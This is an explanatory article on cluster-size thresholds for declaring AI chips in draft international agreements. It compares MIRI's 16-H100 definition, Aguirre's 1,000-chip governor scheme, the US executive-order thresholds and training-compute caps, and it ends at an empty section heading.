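# Cluster-size thresholds for declaring AI chips in draft international agreements

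## What a cluster threshold is and why an agreement would need one

A cluster threshold is the size above which the owner of a group of AI chips must declare the group to an authority. Several draft international agreements on artificial intelligence contain one, because outsiders can count chips far more easily than they can learn what a company or government computes with them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, published such a draft in November 2025. The draft sets the threshold at 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, that much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory has.

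### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built or suited for training and running AI models. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed for rendering images. Researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). MIRI estimates that the H100, a data-centre GPU, has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s match about 50 to 160 home computers.

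A cluster is a set of AI chips housed together or networked so that they can work on one job. Developers of large models need clusters because a single chip would take decades to do the work. They usually keep the chips in one building, since sending data over long distances slows the job down. Sastry and colleagues also count chips in different places as a cluster if they work as a single system.

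FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. Total computation equals speed multiplied by time. An H100 performs about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day at full speed. Sixteen H100s together reach about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

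Because chips differ in speed, drafters usually state thresholds in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one H100. A chip half as fast counts as half a unit. But an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a manufacturer can quote whichever speed it prefers. Total Processing Performance (TPP) corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the precision of its numbers in bits. At 16 bits, the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and the figure is nearly the same at 8 bits.

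### Limiting the training and counting the hardware

Most proposals of this kind start from a training limit, which caps the total FLOP that one training run may use. They cap training because more computation has predictably produced more capable models, so a limit on FLOP roughly limits capability. MIRI's draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, its Strict Threshold, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, its Monitored Threshold. For comparison, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to an estimate MIRI cites; the first was OpenAI's GPT-4.

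A cluster threshold applies to equipment rather than to training itself, so an owner who complies with the training limit may still have to declare a cluster because of what it could do. An owner whose cluster is too small to declare is still bound by the training limit, and could in principle break it by running the machines for long enough.

A training limit is hard to verify on its own because only the developer knows how much computation a model took to train. The finished model is a computer file that doesn't record this. An outsider could estimate it from the size of the model and the volume of training data, but would first need to know that the model existed, and would then need the developer to disclose both figures honestly. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as intangible goods that people can easily share, which makes them hard to control. Chips,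 by contrast, are physical objects that an authority can count and deny people access to, and very few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

An inspector who knows the type and number of chips at a site can calculate the most training it could have done in a given time. A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 11,700 chip-days on H100s at full speed, which is 12 days with 1,000 chips or just under four months with 100. (Real runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.) A site with 100 H100s can do at most about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, so the inspector can rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP there within the past month. A site with 1,000 H100s could do up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the inspector would also have to find out what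 the chips were doing.

This bound holds only if the inspector knows about all the chips. A second cluster in an unlisted building would make calculations about the first one useless. The threshold's main purpose is therefore to make concealment itself a violation. A government that discovers an undeclared cluster above the threshold has to show only that the chips were there and that nobody had declared them. It does not have to prove that anyone used them for forbidden training, which might be impossible after the fact. The parties accept that they will not know about clusters below the threshold, so its level in effect sets how much unobserved computing power they will tolerate in any one place.

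### What the owner of a declared cluster must do

Declaring a cluster can mean anything from filling in a form to giving up possession of the machines, so a proposed threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which duty it triggers.

The lightest duty is a single report in which the owner tells an authority how many chips of which type a site contains, and perhaps who uses them. This shows where large clusters are, but it goes out of date as soon as the owner buys, sells or moves hardware. A register tracks the chips over time, so an authority can compare the chips that left the factory with those that owners have declared and check for discrepancies. Sastry and colleagues examine an international AI chip registry, along with required reports from cloud providers and AI developers on the computation they use for training.

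Reports and registers don't show how chips are used. To learn that, an authority has to monitor the workload, the jobs that the chips run. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways the authority could confirm a fact about a job, such as that it stayed under a FLOP limit, without reading the owner's code or data. They also warn that some of the ideas in their survey still need fundamental research, and they disagree about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Under MIRI's draft, a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify that its chips are doing no prohibited training or research.

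The most demanding duty is consolidation, which means placing declared chips in a limited number of facilities that inspectors can monitor. MIRI's draft requires it of every cluster above the threshold, with START I, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, as one of its models. The practical reason is that inspectors can watch a few dozen large sites but not many thousands of small ones. However, a laboratory willing to report its 16 H100s once a year may object strongly to moving them into a building that somebody else supervises. MIRI's draft imposes this duty at a very low threshold, and much of the disagreement about the threshold is better understood as disagreement about combining the two.

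### The difficulty of choosing a number

A high threshold would let small projects go undeclared. If an agreement required declaration only above 10,000 H100s, the owner of 1,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks without declaring them. The problem grows with time, since better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability and better chips supply more computation for the same money. Sastry and colleagues say that both trends limit any policy that works through hardware, and that some narrow models with dangerous capabilities already need little computation.

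A low threshold would cover owners who have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as university departments and small companies. They would face paperwork or worse, and the authority would collect information about their work that they may have good reason to keep private. A low threshold is also harder to enforce. The usual case for governing AI through chips relies on the scale of frontier development, which Sastry and colleagues describe as often requiring thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre with a heavy demand for power. A cluster of sixteen chips lacks the size and power demand that make such a data centre visible. A rule that many owners could quietly ignore would also weaken the agreement between states, because neither government could be sure how many small clusters the other had failed to find or had chosen not to look for.

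Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale AI computing out of governance and concentrating on industrial-scale hardware. They expect other policies to deal with dangerous systems that need little computation. MIRI also wants to exempt most household and personal use, but it sets the threshold just above household scale. They differ mainly over how much harm a single missed project could do. If the harm would be serious but limited, a high threshold is reasonable even though some projects will escape it. MIRI believes that superintelligence built anywhere would probably cause human extinction, and if that is right, one undeclared cluster of sufficient size defeats the whole agreement. A reader who rejects that premise has much less reason to accept a threshold of 16.

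### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No international agreement in force contains a cluster threshold. Existing international texts on AI, including the OECD principles, the UNESCO recommendations and the declarations of successive summits, supply "vocabulary without obligation", according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express. The column argues for a verification regime based on monitoring computing power, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and limited to the most capable systems.

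The United States has moved away from binding rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Days later President Trump announced the White House Accord, in which technology companies promised to monitor their models internally, to have a team verify that monitoring, and to accept outside auditors and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and none of those promises involves declaring chips to another government. In November Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.)

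Twenty countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" around the UN General Assembly in September. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the signatories want mandatory model testing, reports between governments on serious incidents, and consideration of a UN body that could set standards and verify compliance. The thresholds in their text concern what AI systems can do. A verification body might well need a hardware threshold too, but the signatories have not proposed one. The United States and China, where most of the relevant chips and developers are, did not sign.

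During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Tribune's columnist pointed out that the two sides had no shared definition of an incident, so neither could be sure when to use the line. Agreeing on what counts as a cluster, and then on a threshold size, would be much harder.

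Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The US-China AI dialogue had a separate date, 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Neither government appears to have announced that this round dealt with hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had already called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The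 Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

MIRI does not expect states to adopt its draft in one step either. It proposes that each country first track AI hardware at home and share limited information, that officials then establish secure lines of communication, and that negotiations on verifiable limits follow. The US and China have agreed on a line of communication but have announced no arrangement to count chips. For now, the US government treats chips mainly as something to keep from China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent.

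## The thresholds that have been proposed and what each would require

Published hardware thresholds range from 8 chips to about 100,000. The lowest comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for an international ban on superintelligence. MIRI's draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the limit at 16. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, suggests a threshold of about 1,000 in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The US government chose about 100,000 in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, and in a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. Most other proposals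 for international agreements limit training and set no hardware threshold.

| Proposal | Date | Threshold as stated | H100-equivalents | Duty above the threshold | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | 8 chips | 8 | Accept monitoring | A level that is clearly safe |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Declare the chips, keep them in a monitored facility, accept continuous checks on their use | Makes banned training impractically slow while sparing nearly all individuals |
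| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 2025 | 10^18 FLOP/s | About 1,000 | Use chips that need regular permission from a remote controller | Helps enforce caps on training and running AI; no separate reason for the figure |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 | Report the cluster's existence, location and computing power | National defence and the reliability of advanced AI |
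| Commerce Department's proposed rule | September 2024 | 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 | Report every quarter | Carries out the executive order |

The conversions assume 16-bit numbers. The executive order counted integer and floating-point operations alike and made no adjustment for precision, so at the H100's 8-bit speed its threshold equals about 50,000 chips.

### MIRI's two numbers

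Eight H100s fill one standard server. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sets the threshold at 16. A footnote describes the book's figure of eight as a "clearly-safe limit" and 16 as "likely still safe for some time yet", but gives no calculation for the doubling. Both this draft and MIRI's November draft describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study, and Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to come down again, perhaps to eight.

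The website text and the November draft both set the threshold at 16 but put different institutions in charge. Under the website text, a new International Superintelligence Agency administers the treaty. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most questions by majority. Under the November draft, a coalition replaces the agency, and its council at first consists only of the United States and China, each with a veto. The approval process for medium-sized training runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, also differs. Under the website text, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. Under the November draft, the developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the threshold of 16.

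The November draft requires each government to find the clusters above that threshold, bring them into declared facilities and give the coalition's technical body a register of them, all within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. The register covers the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where these exist, and the connections between them. Governments must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. The facilities must be easy for inspectors to reach; the draft suggests within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

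Under consolidation, a large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, with inspectors watching it, while the owner of a small cluster might have to ship the machines to a larger facility and use them over a network. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because companies that rent cloud computing already work this way. The comparison is fair for routine computing but weaker for owners who bought their machines to keep data or research in-house.

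The agreement also restricts chips below the threshold. Owners may keep them anywhere, but may not link them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales so that they notice when someone assembles a new cluster. MIRI chose not to require registration of every chip because it expects few powerful chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters.

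### Aguirre's line at 1,000 chips

Aguirre proposes two caps to illustrate one way of carrying out what he calls a gate closure, a halt before AI becomes too powerful for people to control. No model may use more than 10^27 FLOP in training or run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. The second cap equals the American reporting threshold, but it limits the speed of one AI system, whereas the American threshold applied to the capacity of a whole cluster. Under Aguirre's caps, a company could own far more than 100,000 H100s if it divided them among separate systems.

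His cluster threshold is a hundred times lower, at 10^18 FLOP/s. Chips in a high-speed cluster of that capacity would send readings to a remote "governor" and regularly request permission to continue. The main essay of *Keep the Future Human* explains that the governor could license a fixed amount of computation at a time, and could switch a model off by withholding the next licence. A list of permitted connections between chips could also limit how fast a model runs.

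The US would impose these requirements first, within about a year, on every maker of AI hardware that operates in the country or sells to its government. Developers would separately register any training run above 10^25 FLOP. An international agreement would then extend the hardware requirements to other countries, and the chips would eventually send data on their use directly to an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Manufacturers would bear much of the duty because they must build the controls, whereas MIRI's draft relies on owners to declare their chips and on governments to find undeclared ones.

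Scher and colleagues doubt that remote control is reliable enough yet for this role. An owner could decline to install new firmware, and inspectors cannot rule out misuse of chips whose location they don't know. Aguirre thinks software updates could add many controls to existing chips, but he also expects the more robust ones to need new generations of hardware. Writing in late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They accept that such mechanisms might eventually make physical consolidation unnecessary. A threshold of 1,000 enforced through controls on the chips could then be less intrusive than a threshold of 100 enforced by inspectors.

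### The American precedents

Executive Order 14110 required companies and other organisations to tell the federal government if they acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, and to report its location and total computing power. It separately required reports from developers who trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order did not limit how much hardware anyone could own or how large a model anyone could train.

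In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have made these duties quarterly and kept the same two figures. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The American threshold is therefore a precedent for drafting a cluster rule, but it provides little experience of administering one.

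The order's high figure suited its purpose. A government that only wants to know where its largest computing sites are loses little by ignoring the others. An agreement that forbids some training has to consider what the undeclared clusters could do. One way to compare the proposals is to ask how long a cluster just below each hardware threshold would take, at full speed, to reach the same author's limit on training:

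- Under the executive order, a cluster just below 10^20 operations per second could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. The owner would then have to report the model, though not the cluster.
- Under MIRI's draft, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP.
- Under Aguirre's scheme, a cluster just below 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 32 years to reach his cap of 10^27 FLOP.

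By this measure Aguirre's threshold is the most cautious of the three, although it allows about 60 times as many unsupervised chips as MIRI's. This is because his training cap is 1,000 times higher. The measure doesn't assess whether that cap is itself low enough, and on MIRI's view of the danger it is much too high. A cluster threshold means little without its training cap, since a limit of 1,000 chips would be very strict with a cap of 10^27 FLOP and nearly useless with one of 10^24.

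### Proposals that limit only training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that appeared from 2023 onwards and found that most would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation, as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. These thresholds are generally lower than those in national and regional law. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties above 10^25 FLOP, and the US executive order used 10^26.

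*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes one of the lowest thresholds. Developers using more than 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security, and a moratorium would begin at 10^24 FLOP. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, drafted by Tolga Bilge, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP in a 2023 proposal for certifying how well each country regulates civilian AI. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed 10^25 FLOP.

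Each of these training figures can be converted into the number of chips needed to reach it in a given time, though none is itself a cluster threshold. The last column below gives the number of H100s needed to reach each figure in 30 days at full speed.

| Proposal | Training threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | H100s that reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Safeguards and audits | Fewer than 1 |
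| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint laboratory may train | About 39 |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | Moratorium | About 390 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | Regulation under international certification | About 390 |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | About 3,900 |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban | About 9,800 |

A single H100 could pass Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold in 12 days. Inspectors could not plausibly enforce that limit by counting chips, so they would have to rely on developers reporting themselves or on informers. Miotti and Wasil's moratorium applies at 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold as MIRI's ban, and a government verifying it would face the same choice of cluster size as MIRI did. The higher thresholds are easier to verify because exceeding them would take hardware that outsiders can see. To reach 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP within a month, a violator would need a data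 centre of nearly 10,000 chips.

Some proposals set no numerical threshold for training computation or hardware. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues also cover, define their levels by whether the risk is "tolerable" or "unacceptable". This avoids tying the agreement to a number that will become outdated, but it gives inspectors nothing they can measure at a site. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a threshold on training computation, with audits by a network of national AI safety institutes that could order a pause.

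ControlAI, a British campaign group, belongs near this end of the range. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2024), would first have countries pass laws to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, and then create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. The plan's executive summary contains no hardware figure. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* favours training computation over model size as a trigger because computation is easier to monitor. ControlAI has since argued against treating hardware as the main target. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* says that a domestic ban on new data centres would not stop companies from pursuing superintelligence, and favours a global prohibition under which countries bind themselves on condition that others do too. This leaves open how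 the parties to a global prohibition would check on one another, which would probably still require counting chips.

Research on verification mostly takes the threshold as given. A 2024 study by Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways of detecting unauthorised training and data centres, but left the definition of "unauthorised" to the agreement. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues covers only AI development and deployment on thousands of high-end chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, also discusses large-scale computing without defining it as a number of chips. This research therefore supports verification at industrial scale but is much less informative about clusters of 16 chips.

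### The case for a high line

A high threshold would require declarations only from sites that other governments can detect. Its main advantage is that each party can check the other's declarations against what its own satellites and intelligence services observe. The UN brief describes large-scale AI computing as detectable. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000.

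Independent detection matters because the likely parties don't trust each other, and Scher and colleagues predict that each will assume the other is hiding chips. If the United States declares 40 large sites and China can see 40 for itself, China has some reason to believe the declaration. But China can't tell an honest American declaration from a dishonest one if the agreement also covers many thousands of small clusters that it cannot see.

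MIRI's own commentary cites an arms control precedent, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this large gap in exchange for a ban they could enforce. Eleven years later they agreed on a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Supporters of a high threshold can argue that AI should follow the same sequence, with a modest agreement now and a stricter one after inspectors have gained experience and better tools.

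Critics of a low cluster threshold can also question the training limit that makes it necessary. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and none caused the catastrophe that MIRI fears. If the danger begins well above the training compute of existing models, the agreement can allow much larger undeclared clusters. With the two-year margin implied by MIRI's figures, a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would require a cluster threshold of about 16,000 H100s, and intelligence services can probably find clusters of that size.

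The argument's weakness is that it depends on that higher training limit. If the ban started at 10^24 FLOP, a cluster just under a 10,000-chip declaration threshold could complete a forbidden run in little more than a day. Because the undeclared site itself would be legal, an accuser would also have to prove what its owner had computed there.

### The case for a low line

A low threshold would cover every cluster that could complete a dangerous training run in a reasonable time. Its supporters set the training limit first, then work out how much unobserved hardware is compatible with it. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves room for very little, since just 32 H100s at full speed would reach it in a year. The threshold of 16 H100s doubles that to two years, giving informers more time to come forward or inspectors more time to find the machines.

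MIRI sets its training limit low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that researchers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The good record of existing models is therefore limited evidence about future ones. An agreement that waits for a clear sign of danger might come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist and people could copy it. Algorithms also keep improving, so a limit that looks too strict when the parties sign would become less so.

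A low threshold also makes it harder to evade the agreement by splitting chips among many buildings. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. Under a 10,000-chip threshold, a government could lawfully keep 50 undeclared sites of 9,000 chips each, or 450,000 in all, and work on ways to train a single model across them. Under a 16-chip threshold, 50 undeclared sites could hold at most 800 chips. Keeping 9,000 chips undeclared would require more than 560 locations, each with its own staff, deliveries and risk of discovery.

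Supporters argue that a rule can be worthwhile even where satellites cannot enforce it, because governments have other means within their own borders. They can require reports from owners, examine chip distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and send police where they suspect concealment. Chemical weapons and nuclear inspectors also rely on declarations backed by inspection, not only on what is visible from space.

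These methods work best when the government wants to find the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might deliberately undermine its own search, and they say it is a significant challenge to be confident that no party has a secret project. They propose adding intelligence gathering, whistleblower protections and short-notice inspections. A low threshold is therefore much more convincing as a check on a private company or a rogue laboratory than on a government that has decided to cheat. This is a serious limitation for a treaty between the United States and China, though a high threshold would address it only by permitting clusters that such a government might otherwise hide.

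The parties could also start with a high threshold and lower it in stages. Scher and colleagues outline a timetable in which governments declare and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller ones to follow. Inspectors would start with the sites they can check most easily and build capacity as the number of sites grew. MIRI also points out that the delay would give a government or company that intended to cheat more time to hide its chips and set up secret data centres before the lower threshold applied.

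## Defining what counts as one cluster

MIRI's draft uses the legal term "covered chip cluster" for a group of chips that must go into a declared facility. Its definition of the term addresses when chips count as one group. Under a limit of 16 H100s, for example, an owner with 24 in one rack is clearly over the limit, but three university groups with eight each are over it only if the agreement adds their chips together.

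Under the definition, a group of chips counts as one cluster if it passes both a size test and a connection test. The group is large enough if its chips together exceed 16 H100s in computing speed or 1,280 GB in memory. The chips count as connected if they are physically co-located, if data can move between the machines at more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

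### Computing speed and the TPP formula

The definition adds up the speed of the chips instead of counting them, and MIRI derived the figure of 16 from its limit on training. In Total Processing Performance, the measure that adjusts speed for precision, 16 H100s reach 253,440. *Article II* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty gives the exact formula:

TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length of the multiply input

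A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Training a neural network consists mostly of these operations, and MacTOPS measures how many trillion of them a chip performs per second. The TPP formula doubles this number to count the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840.

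The word "non-sparse" excludes a speed that Nvidia often advertises, which is twice the ordinary speed. Recent Nvidia chips can reach it by skipping part of a calculation when half of the numbers in it are zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. For the H100 at 16 bits, the advertised figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second. An official who used that figure would count eight H100s as 16.

The formula doesn't specify which bit length to use when different ones give different results. The choice hardly matters for the H100, but it does for the B300, which Nvidia built to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. The B300's TPP is about 36,000 at 16 bits and more than 50,000 at 4 bits, so it could count as 2.3 H100s or as more than three. Requiring owners to use the highest figure would remove the ambiguity.

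### Which chips belong together

Co-location is the easiest test to apply because an inspector can see that machines share a room. Network connections are harder to verify, since an owner can rewire a network in an afternoon and change it back after the inspector leaves. Co-location also covers chips in storage, because chips in the same place count together even if no cable connects them.

The draft doesn't specify how close chips must be to count as one cluster. One of its examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, so a shared building is evidently close enough. It is unclear whether neighbouring buildings on a campus or separate halls on one industrial site also count. The parties could set a distance in metres or treat each street address as one place. A distance would be harder to evade by dividing up a property, but it could also group unrelated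 neighbours' machines into one cluster.

The bandwidth test covers machines in different places with a fast connection between them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Sending that much data once takes about 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, the speed of a good home connection, and 45 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. An H100 server built for large training clusters typically has eight network ports of 400 Gbit/s each, and using all eight could send the data in about a third of a second.

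MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections between AI machines in a data centre but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or other building. A household would therefore be very unlikely to meet the test by accident, while purpose-built AI clusters exceed it many times over.

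The test's wording is less clear than its purpose. It refers to "inter-node aggregate bandwidth", which the draft defines as the sum of bandwidth between distinct machines. Thirty office computers with ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections might total 30 Gbit/s, although no two of them could exchange data faster than 1 Gbit/s. MIRI's comparison with home internet suggests that the drafters meant the connection to each machine. The text would need to specify this, because otherwise adding machines to a network would make the test easier to meet.

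The workload test covers chips that are neither close together nor connected at high speed, if they work on the same job. Without it, an owner could avoid the definition by spreading machines out and keeping every connection just below 25 Gbit/s. But an inspector can't tell just by looking at the chips whether they work on the same job, and would need records, network traffic or a witness.

The workload test also isn't limited to AI. In the research project Folding@home, volunteers lend their home computers, including the graphics chips, to simulate how proteins move. If those chips count as AI chips, the volunteers' machines together fit the definition, and governments would have to move them all into monitored facilities. MIRI surely doesn't intend this. The parties could exempt work unrelated to AI, but inspectors would then need a way to confirm that it was unrelated.

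### Network tests in the American rules

The American precedents set much higher connection speeds. Executive Order 14110 covered machines in a single data centre networked at over 100 Gbit/s. The Commerce Department's proposed rule raised this to 300 Gbit/s, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted. A higher figure makes a rule narrower because fewer clusters have connections that fast.

The proposed rule also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. According to a summary by another law firm, Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, the rule would have applied to machines "transitively connected" at more than 300 Gbit/s. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast connections joins them, even without a direct link. A company with two neighbouring data centres and a fast cable between them would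 have had to add their computing power together under the proposed rule, but not under the order.

Both American texts covered a cluster only if it had a fast network, which is just one of three ways to qualify under MIRI's definition. Neither American rule would have required a report on a building with 200,000 H100s linked at 10 Gbit/s, because the network is too slow. MIRI's definition would cover the building because the chips are in the same place. The American tests capture machines that are ready for large training runs, but not those that an owner could make ready by installing faster cables.

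### The memory limit

Until April 2026, the definition measured a cluster's size by computing speed alone. MIRI then added the memory limit of 1,280 GB, 16 times the 80 GB in an H100, after finding that owners could evade the earlier definition. It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion.

A chip's memory holds the model and the data the chip is working on. Speed and memory don't rise together from one chip to the next. Nvidia's H200, for example, is as fast as the H100 but has more memory (141 GB). Scher and colleagues originally treated memory as secondary, and they still write in their commentary that measures such as memory matter less than operations per second.

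The amendment introduced a new ambiguity about which memory counts. The definition refers to "accelerator memory", but MIRI's announcement describes the same limit as applying to "high-bandwidth memory". High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and manufacturers use it mainly in data-centre hardware. Gaming cards use a cheaper type, and some desktop computers have a single pool of ordinary memory that the main processor and the graphics processor share. If the limit applies only to high-bandwidth memory, it excludes both. If it covers any memory that an AI chip can use, it includes them and, for some quite modest machines, is much stricter than the speed limit.

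The drafters have also not made the change in every text. An appendix to MIRI's draft, on how governments should find chips, still defines a covered cluster by speed alone. As of June 2026, the treaty text on the book's website did too.

### Applying the definition

The table applies both size limits to several groups of machines, each in one building. The speed and memory figures come from the manufacturers' specifications, without the doubling for sparsity.

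| Hardware in one building | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Memory (GB) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 | Equals both limits, so not covered |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | 1,920 | Covered by speed and memory |
| Two eight-chip H200 servers | 16 | 2,256 | Covered by memory only |
| One eight-chip B200 server | 18 | 1,440 | Covered by speed and memory |
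| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 182 | About 13,400 | Covered by speed and memory |
| 32 Google TPU v6e chips | 30 | 1,024 | Covered by speed only |
| 40 gaming PCs, each with an RTX 5090 | 17 | 1,280 | Covered by speed, if gaming cards are AI chips |
| 11 Nvidia DGX Spark desktops | 1.4 | 1,408 | Covered by memory only, if shared memory counts |

The draft has no rule for a cluster of exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Its duty to declare applies to clusters with a capacity greater than 16, while its permission to keep chips elsewhere applies to those with less than 16. Two eight-chip H100 servers add up to exactly 16, and since these servers are a standard product, this is probably one of the most common sizes near the threshold. Changing "less than 16" to "16 or less" would fix the gap.

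An eight-chip server exceeds the limits if each chip has more than twice the speed of an H100 or more than 160 GB of memory. Nvidia's specifications give the B200, from the generation after the H100, about 2.3 times the H100's speed and 180 GB of memory, so a single B200 server exceeds both limits. A laboratory that replaced two H100 servers with one B200 server would newly have to declare its chips, even though it would own half as many. "Two servers" therefore won't remain an accurate way to describe the threshold to owners for long.

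The GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 chips that Nvidia sells as one system. Its speed is about 11 times the limit, and its memory is about 10 times the limit. It doesn't matter whether the cabinet is regarded as one machine or many, because the chips are in the same place. MIRI lists it as an example of a covered cluster, along with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 TPU v6e chips and every supercomputer. The speed limit is still necessary because a memory limit alone would not cover the TPU group, which has less memory than 16 H100s.

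#### Separate owners in one building

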